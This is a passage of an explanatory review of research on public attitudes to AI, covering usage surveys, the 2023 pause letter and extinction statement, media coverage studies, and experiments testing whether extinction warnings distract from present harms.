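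Employees also found Copilot less useful than they had expected. Their average rating of its usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, but their trust in it and their intention to keep using it hardly changed. Many had planned to make charts and slides with it and didn't, but they kept using it for emails and summaries.

Shoghli and colleagues also emphasise that 13 of the 19 keenest employees became less keen and 14 of the 35 most sceptical became more positive. They think experience corrected both hopes and fears. It may have, but some of this change would have happened anyway. People who give extreme answers in one survey, partly because of their mood that day, tend to give less extreme ones in the next, an effect known as regression to the mean.

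The trial had no comparison group, so news about AI and jobs in 2025 could have caused some of the new worry. The training could have reduced the earlier worries, because it taught people how Copilot handled data and told them not to enter confidential material. It's hard to know how far the results apply beyond this state agency or the first two months.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. In the last round, 47.8% of participants correctly answered the hardest of four maths problems, but confidence in the answers was 34.6 points higher. Participants were also less sure that they could prove an answer correct than that it was correct. Heavy users may therefore rely on AI most for the problems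 where they are least able to check its answers.

The study is very weak evidence of change, though. Its three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and new people joined along the way. Daily use rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23, but keen newcomers could have produced much of that rise. The researchers ran no significance tests and call the study a pilot. It also provides little evidence on whether anyone came to like or fear AI, because its main results concern how people solve problems and how confident they are.

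*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), the longest study of ordinary users, followed 114 American adults from June 2024 to August 2025. Their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, on a scale from 5 to 20. The rise was too large to be chance, but most people stayed near the bottom of the scale, and only 41% scored higher at the end than at the start. On five-point scales, both positive and negative attitudes toward AI weakened, from 3.84 to 3.65 and from 3.45 to 3.17 respectively.

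Suh and colleagues describe this as people becoming more dependent on AI while their feelings about it fade. The idea is appealing because people rarely have strong feelings about tools they use every day, but it depends on how the team scored the attitude questionnaire. The questionnaire's designers score its negative half in reverse, so that a lower number means a harsher opinion. If Suh's team did the same, the participants became more negative on both halves, which would match the national polls better.

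Of the 149 people who finished the original study, 35 didn't answer the final survey. They were younger and more impulsive on average than those who did, and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition. The AI models also changed a great deal in that year, so participants were judging a different product at the end than at the start.

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed digital painters in China from 2021 to 2025, with interviews and surveys every year. The study started with 17 painters and ended with 13. They first resisted AI, then adopted it for practical reasons and later began to rethink their own role. Many took it up reluctantly because their peers had. Their worries about copyright and making a living grew as the tools spread. The sample is too small for percentages to mean much, but the interviews show how use and worry can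 rise together, since seeing other painters use AI may lead a painter both to adopt it and to fear it.

### Assigning people to use AI

None of these before-and-after comparisons can separate the effect of using AI from everything else that happened in the meantime. An experiment that gives AI to some people and not to others can. Suh's participants had taken part in something close to this in 2024, when the original team asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal struggles, stress and similar subjects for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. Another 60 people carried on as usual.

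A year later, the 69 people left in the first group scored 3.71 for positive attitudes, and the 45 left in the second scored 3.55. For negative attitudes, the scores were 3.21 and 3.11. Chance could easily produce both differences. The groups did not clearly differ in dependence either.

The experiment can't rule out an effect of AI use on opinion. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, about half a standard deviation or more. The comparison group was also free to use AI, as was everyone over the following year. The experiment tested five weeks of extra, emotional conversation with AI, which is very different from how most people use it. Among the American adults Gottfried and colleagues surveyed, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 10% use them for emotional support.

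### Three explanations

The evidence supports, at most, the claim that using AI replaces some worries with others. A broader claim, that people become more worried once they try AI and see how much of their own work it can do, is one possible answer to the puzzle. The rise in concern about jobs and skills in North Carolina fits this explanation, as does the example of the Chinese painters. But the timing in Pew's data does not, because concern rose before most people had used a chatbot and then stayed level as tens of millions more started using one. Frequent users are also more favourable towards AI than other people.

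Another explanation is that worry spreads among people who don't use AI, through the news, friends and politics. A rough calculation shows that this must be at least partly right for 2023. In 2022, 38% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, and a year later 18% had used ChatGPT. If those users started out as worried as everyone else, about 11% of all adults (62% of 18%) were users who weren't yet mainly concerned. Even if all of them had become mainly concerned, they would account for only about 11 points of the 14-point rise, and the tweets from that winter show that plenty of users were delighted.

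The same arithmetic makes this answer unlikely for 2026. Only 27% of Quinnipiac's respondents had never used AI tools. If 44% of them already expected harm in 2025, like the public as a whole, about 15% of all adults were non-users who did not yet expect it. For this group alone to produce the 11-point rise, nearly three-quarters of them would have had to change their minds within a year. It is much more likely that many users also came to expect harm.

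The remaining possibility is that people separate a useful tool from an industry they fear, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. In Gottfried's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users feel helped and one in ten feel hurt. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good. Their expectations for themselves were much more evenly split, with 31% expecting it to be bad and 23% good. Ipsos's October poll has a similar gap between the two questions, with 57% calling AI bad for society but only 49% calling it bad for them personally and 50% calling it good.

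Distrust of the companies is widespread too. About six in ten of Gottfried's respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 5% said the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests, 47% said they don't and 46% didn't know enough to say. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% answered no, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People more familiar with AI seem to be more suspicious of those who run it, even though they are also more excited about the technology.

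This explanation also has problems. People often rate their own circumstances above the country's, on crime or schools for instance, so some of the gap between how they see AI's effect on themselves and on society may have nothing to do with AI. And the 55% in Quinnipiac's poll expected harm in their own day-to-day lives, not just to society. Daily life includes fake videos, electricity bills and a child looking for a first job, as well as the chatbot on someone's phone. Quinnipiac found that 65% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. People who find AI useful don't necessarily believe what it tells them, either. Only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier.

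Even so, the third explanation fits the polls of 2026 best. Under it, use and worry can grow in the same people, even if none of them has had a bad experience with a chatbot. The second is more convincing for 2023, when most of those who became worried had never used one. These are judgements, because none of the polls compares the same people's views before and after they started using AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania may be able to do better. It sorts respondents into non-users, light users and heavy users by how much they used AI in the past month, and it surveyed a panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with 93% retention. If enough non-users had started using AI by the summer, the center could compare how their answers changed with how the answers of people who still hadn't started changed.

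## The open letters of 2023: how extinction became a news story

Most of the Americans who became mainly concerned about AI between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys had probably never used ChatGPT, so something other than experience must have worried them, and the news is an obvious candidate. Between late March and the end of May 2023, two open letters, a magazine article and a resignation brought the warning that AI could end humanity from specialist websites to front pages and a White House press briefing.

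### From the pause letter to the one-sentence statement

The first letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. Someone shared the letter on social media too early, and pranksters added false names to the list of signatories. When Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

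The letter built up gradually to its most alarming claim. Its central passage asked whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, to automate every job, to develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk losing control of civilisation. Many readers could already picture the first two. The last two summarise the existential risk argument, though the letter never uses the word "extinction".

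Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for some twenty years, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article for Time on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built such an AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He argued that humanity couldn't learn from this mistake as it had from others, because nobody would be left to try again. He wanted governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, to bomb a data centre that broke the ban if they had to, and to make preventing extinction through AI a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing that week. Even some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears were dismayed that he was prepared to threaten nuclear powers.

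Geoffrey Hinton was much harder to dismiss as an outsider. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had left his post as a vice-president at Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* adds that he later tweeted that Google had acted responsibly. In the interview, which Fortune (2023) quoted, he regretted his life's work because he saw no easy way to stop "bad actors from using it for bad things". He also feared a threat from AI itself, which made a stronger headline than misuse. In one headline from that spring, collected by the Columbia Journalism Review, the "Godfather of AI" warned that AI "could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it".

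Hinton hadn't signed the pause letter, but on 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It urged the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the other prominent signers, including the heads of three frontier labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed the statement.

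### Why one sentence attracted different signers

| | Pause letter | One-sentence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by "nonhuman minds", loss of control | Extinction |
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk a global priority |
| Who should act | AI labs, or governments if the labs don't | Nobody in particular |
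| Some well-known signers | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, Russell | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |

The heads of the labs could hardly have signed the first text, which called on them to stop work on their most important product and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The second text committed them to nothing specific. Making something a global priority could mean a ban, a licensing law, more money for research, or having a careful company build the technology before a careless one does. The sentence also gave no date or probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 50%.

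A short letter also gives readers fewer claims to reject. Suppose a letter makes ten claims, and one in ten sympathetic readers rejects each of them, independently of the others. Only about 35% of these readers would accept the whole letter (0.9¹⁰), while 90% would accept a letter with only one of the claims. The organisers of the statement had something similar in mind when they wrote, in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might overcome this obstacle.

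Real signers are less strict than the readers in this calculation. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early supporters of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, mostly to the first hundred signers with public addresses and to early signers from MIT, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter.

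Most wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. Their own worries included false information, lost jobs, the concentration of power and damage to the environment. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

Roughly three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed didn't contribute, and signers with reservations may have been more eager than others to explain themselves. Even so, the interviews show that newspapers couldn't safely assume everyone who signed the letter was predicting doom. A signature on the one-sentence statement is better evidence that the person takes extinction seriously, because the statement contained no other claim. But it reveals almost nothing about what that person wants governments to do.

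### The rhetoric of the warnings

Both texts used history to make an unfamiliar danger easier to grasp, and the pause letter took its examples from biology. A footnote listed human cloning, inherited changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them) as cases where society had already "hit pause". The institute later added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after halting some of them. These examples are meant to show that a pause is possible, but they are weak support for a pause in AI, because no rich industry depended on cloning people, while several of the world's largest companies were racing to sell chatbots.

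The Center for AI Safety chose comparisons that show how serious the danger is. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted the kind of discussion that nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb. The signers of the center's one-sentence statement had agreed that the AI risk deserved priority alongside nuclear war. The headline of the press release announcing it went further and described the risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the danger that nobody had signed.

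Comparisons with nuclear weapons were already common in research on AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use them. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful without being close, because failures are instructive and the history makes radical proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s, governments seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

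One of those failures, the Baruch Plan, bears directly on the pause letter. According to a study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected this American proposal because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A halt at the level of GPT-4 invites the same suspicion, since OpenAI already had GPT-4 and most of its rivals had nothing as good. The institute answered worries about rivals by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may reassure the leader, but it gives rivals little reason to agree to a pause.

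The nuclear comparison can also support the opposite policy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended developing human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Someone who accepts that AI resembles the bomb may well conclude that their own country should develop it first. Others think the comparison makes people too fatalistic. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the reasoning of people with different views of AI risk, finds military AI frightening but rejects the nuclear analogy and sees grounds for measured optimism.

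The signers' standing was the other main reason the statement was persuasive. The press release mentions three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as people who wrote standard textbooks and the two most cited computer scientists. For readers who can't judge the technical argument, this is good evidence that the fear is not confined to cranks. It is poor evidence of how likely extinction is, because nobody counted the people who disagreed and didn't sign. The survey of AI researchers that October, with its median of 5%, is better evidence of that, despite its low response rate.

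Neither text gave a probability, so the numbers that circulated were mostly counts of signatories. After a few days, the institute reported that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page now shows 31,810, perhaps because it removed names that it couldn't verify. Such counts show how widely a letter spread among people inclined to agree with it. The Center for AI Safety also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Its release doesn't include the wording of the question or the other possible answers, and both can change such a figure considerably.

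The science fiction imagery came mostly from the press, although phrases like "nonhuman minds" encouraged it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls a June 2023 Time cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted, and a headline elsewhere about evil robots rising up "like the Terminator". The Terminator is a poor illustration of the signers' argument, which does not depend on malice. A reader who pictures an evil robot can reject the warning because robots don't hate anyone, without having considered that argument.

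That picture may be hard to change. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 57 interviews with AI professionals, from 2021 and 2023, with a computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets. They conclude that decades of films have made humanlike, science-fiction AI one of the most common ways of seeing the technology. Dramatic words can also put people off. One interviewee said of hearing "catastrophic" or similar terms, "I switch off completely". Anthis and colleagues suspect that warnings can also backfire because investors may hear "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" as "superintelligence is coming", though they did not measure this effect.

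### How much of the coverage was about extinction

Content studies, in which researchers or software sort large numbers of articles, can show whether the whole press has taken up a subject or a striking cover only makes it seem that way.

Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and colleagues examined the volume and tone of AI news for an article in Nature Human Behaviour. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024) summarises the results: AI coverage surged in 2023, 46% of articles on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) were negative, and positive coverage declined. Gilardi and colleagues distinguish four narratives:

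- **Existential risk:** future systems could escape human control and cause catastrophe, even extinction.
- **Effective accelerationism:** developers should move fast, because AI's benefits far outweigh its minimal risks.
- **Immediate risks to society:** deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access matter more than speculation about the distant future.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should deal with present and existential dangers together.

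The second and third narratives both reject the priority the first gives to extinction, but for opposite reasons. The third includes the distraction objection, which critics raised against the pause letter almost immediately. The 46% figure doesn't show how common each narrative was, because articles about deepfakes and articles about extinction can both count as negative.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) gives a better idea of how much news coverage dealt with extinction. It sorts news about AI's harms in six regions by type of risk, and an article can fall under more than one type. In North America, 50.9% of this coverage concerned risks to society, 32.9% concerned law and rights, and only 6.7% concerned existential risks, such as extinction. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%.

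Other research also suggests that press coverage was more measured than its covers. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed three leading American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only developers or vendors talked about their own products. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found AI coverage largely positive and framed in economic terms. But the imagery of the open letters did spread. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

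### Is the American press unusually fearful of AI?

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They searched for articles on AI from January 2022 to September 2024 and kept 8,924 that were really about it. For comparison, they also drew 1,000 articles per region from those they had rejected, which mentioned AI in passing or matched the search by accident (as "Air India" did). They then used two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to summarise the moral of every article in a sentence, reduce this to a few keywords and rate the tone.

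Human readers checked keywords for 100 articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But the two models' keywords often differed, and their rankings of the most common keywords showed only low or moderate agreement.

North American articles on AI were more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as risk, regulation or harm, by 15.1 percentage points. They were also more negative, but so were the North American articles on other subjects:

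| Estimated share of negative articles | North America (%) | Other regions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 33.1 | 12.8–14.7 |
| Mainly about something else | 40.8 | 14.9–24.5 |

The gap between North America and the other regions is 18 to 20 points for AI and 16 to 26 points for everything else. American and Canadian journalists in the sample were therefore gloomier than those in the other regions about most subjects, but they were less gloomy about AI than about other news.

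Piper and Pearman also compared articles with the same tone, and the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. They take this as further evidence that general negativity accounts for much of the difference. This result is harder to interpret and is weaker evidence than the table's figures for other news, because an article's tone depends partly on its message. A report about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is negative because it is cautionary, so adjusting for tone removes some of the caution that the comparison is meant to explain.

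The English-language Chinese newspapers in the sample are largely state-run and are written for foreigners, so they are a poor guide to what most Chinese people read. The study also can't show whether Americans read more about extinction than other people did, because its "caution" category is broad enough to include an article about copyright rules.

Pew found a 14-point jump in concern in its 2023 survey, which it conducted in the summer, after both letters. The timing fits the extinction warnings as a cause, but it fits equally well with the much more numerous stories about cheating students, fake images or threatened jobs. The small share of extinction stories doesn't rule out a large effect, because a few dramatic front pages can leave a deeper impression than hundreds of routine reports. But nobody followed the same readers through that spring, and the content studies didn't measure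 what readers took from the coverage.

### No lab paused

No major lab announced a pause during the six months. In May 2023, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a model it later presented as better than GPT-4. Musk, the letter's most famous signer, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Governments didn't impose a moratorium either. Rendall and colleagues describe how, by 2026, President Trump was declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the idea that the United States was in a race with China had taken hold in American politics.

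Whether the letter failed depends on what its supporters wanted. In its answers to critics, the institute had called a pause by the competing AI companies its "central hope". It had also written that new rules would take longer than six months and that the letter could help build the political will for them. As an early success, it pointed to UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, which had used the letter to urge governments to act faster on the agency's AI ethics principles. The letter did bring the risks the attention that most of the signers interviewed by Struckman and Kupiec had wanted.

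The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is short, like the Center for AI Safety's sentence, but demands much more than the pause letter did. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. By late 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures.

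## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms? The Zurich experiments

The open letters of 2023 drew much attention to the danger of extinction, and critics objected that this came at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. Some of the first to say so were researchers whose work the pause letter had cited. Their 2021 paper, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", described language models as programs that string together likely words without understanding them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, dated 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They listed three present harms that they thought the letter ignored: companies exploit workers and take people's data to build their products, synthetic media are spreading and reproduce systems of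 oppression, and a few people are gaining ever more power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering overshadowed them.

They also complained that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the software look responsible for what it does, when its builders should be held responsible. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, calls ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

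### Distracting whom?

The distraction objection can be about the public, lawmakers, or money and research effort, and each version needs different evidence.

The claim that extinction warnings distract the public depends on attention being limited. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three other researchers argued that people and institutions can focus on only so much, and that people take cues from each other about what to focus on, so a whole society can fixate on one danger. If they are right, someone who reads about AI killing everyone may worry less about biased software, or at least think and talk about it less.

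Alex Hanna and Emily Bender were more concerned about lawmakers. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and away from wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and wage theft by management software.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan added that extinction framing can lead lawmakers to the wrong remedy. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they argued that people who think of AI like nuclear weapons will want to contain it. Companies would then restrict access to their models, which would make it harder for outside researchers to help fix security flaws. A pause on new models would also not help people harmed by existing ones. Kapoor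 and Narayanan thought product safety and consumer protection law would work better.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that extinction warnings divert money, writing that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from pressing risks. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software. In October 2023, she wrote that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

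### What the participants read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract the public from AI's present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and nobody could take part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

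Each experiment had four main groups. Three of them read five headlines each, with a few opening lines under each headline. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present dangers such as biased decisions, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

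Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The February study asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one, which the researchers call capability. They later realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The June study used all three questions.

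The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
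| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as clear evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Even if the headlines had affected no one, we would expect three or four of those tests to give values below 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted the P-values upwards.

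The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings for present harms also rose, although only the February increase is clear after the adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The seventh result, the drop of 0.42 points in May, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is also on the measure where distraction seems most likely to appear, because someone who has just read about extinction may still expect software to be biased but think the bias trivial by comparison.

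The larger June study didn't find this drop again. Its estimate of 0.11, with an unadjusted P-value of 0.45, implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.18 to +0.40. The study could therefore have missed a drop of about 0.2 points, but hardly one of 0.4. The two studies differed in ways that might matter. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if reading five extinction headlines makes present harms seem less important, the effect is probably small.

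### Are people really more worried about present harms?

In the June study, participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried about present risks". That fairly describes two of the three measures, but on the third, impact, participants rated both kinds of risk about equally.

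People understandably think bias and false information more likely than a catastrophe within ten years, because both already exist. The equal ratings for impact are stranger, since few people would say on reflection that the end of humanity matters about as much as lost jobs. Many participants may have scored both near the top of a scale that stops at 10, or imagined a catastrophe much milder than everyone dying. The ratings are therefore good evidence of what people expect to happen, but weaker evidence of what they want governments to deal with first.

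### What five headlines can't settle

The participants answered questions after a few minutes of reading, but the critics were worried about months of coverage. By February 2024, newspapers had been running front pages about extinction for almost a year. If that coverage had distracted people from present harms, the control group would have been equally distracted, so comparing the groups could not reveal the effect.

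The experiments also left out competition for space. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to move another story, perhaps one about facial recognition, but no story displaced another in the experiments. Participants didn't have to choose between dangers in their ratings either, because they could give both a 10. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi had included measures that come closer to testing the objection. Participants ranked outcomes by impact, judged the importance of other issues in society and could sign a petition for responsible AI development. But in the published article, Hoes and Gilardi judge the distraction hypothesis by the three ratings.

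No group consisted of lawmakers, editors or people who award grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as humanlike, concludes that the Zurich results count against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis". It leaves open how extinction warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The experiments are also more than two years old, and extinction warnings now reach far more people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that one researcher's resignation post in September 2026 drew more than 110 million views. We can't tell from five headlines in 2024 how people react when a warning is all over social media for a week. They might tire of the whole subject or become more suspicious of everything AI companies do.

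### Do worries compete or spread?

Research on other dangers gives some idea of the longer-term effects. The finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources, so fear of one threat leaves less for others. The affect-generalisation hypothesis holds instead that worry about one threat spills over to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* explains both hypotheses and describes the earlier evidence as mixed.

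The pandemic was a natural test of the “finite pool of worry”. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. It found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen, and they even rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Because the participants were the same both times, a change in who was surveyed can't explain the result.

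However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites some evidence that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to media coverage of it fell during the pandemic. These findings are partly compatible with the British panel's, because people can read and talk less about a subject without becoming less concerned about it. But politicians respond to what people talk about as well as what they believe, so steady answers in a survey experiment would not reassure critics who think extinction warnings distract from present harms.

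Fears about AI may also compete less with each other than fears about climate change and a virus do, because extinction and biased software are dangers of the same technology, often from the same companies. Someone who learns that developers can't reliably control what their systems do has a new reason to doubt that developers can keep those systems fair or truthful. The February experiment is consistent with this. Extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause present harms by about two-thirds as much as its perceived capability to cause existential harms, measured on the same five-point scale. The June study found a smaller increase that chance could explain, so the evidence for spillover is suggestive at best.

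Some people who take extinction seriously have also argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent it, as Brauner and Chan did in their 2023 Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Others refused to rank the dangers. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention".

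### What happened to searches, laws and funding

The claims about lawmakers and money concern the world outside the laboratory. In late 2023, an analyst gathered evidence on what had happened to searches, policy and funding since the open letters. The analyst, who works in AI governance, disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on current harms.

The search data cover 14 topics, critics and organisations associated with present harms. For 11 of them, average Google search interest was higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the letters. This alone proves little, since interest in AI was growing anyway. The analyst therefore also estimated how searches for each topic moved with searches for existential risk, allowing for interest in AI generally. Only four of the estimates are clearly different from zero:

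| Topic | Change when searches for existential risk rise by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 standard deviations |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 |
| Copyright | −0.3 |

The analyst concluded that the results mostly showed no distraction, with copyright as a possible exception. But the two clear increases were in searches for participants in the dispute, and the two clear decreases were in searches for its subject matter. Journalists covering the letters may have asked critics such as Bender for a response, which would draw attention to the critics but not to copyright. All four estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the analyst admits is unrealistic.

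The best evidence on policy was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills in 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the objection better. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to extinction and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with present harms.

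Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rely partly on this analysis. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They reconstruct the objection as a claim that extinction talk has four effects, followed by a claim that these effects distract from present harms:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
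2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It allows companies to direct public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

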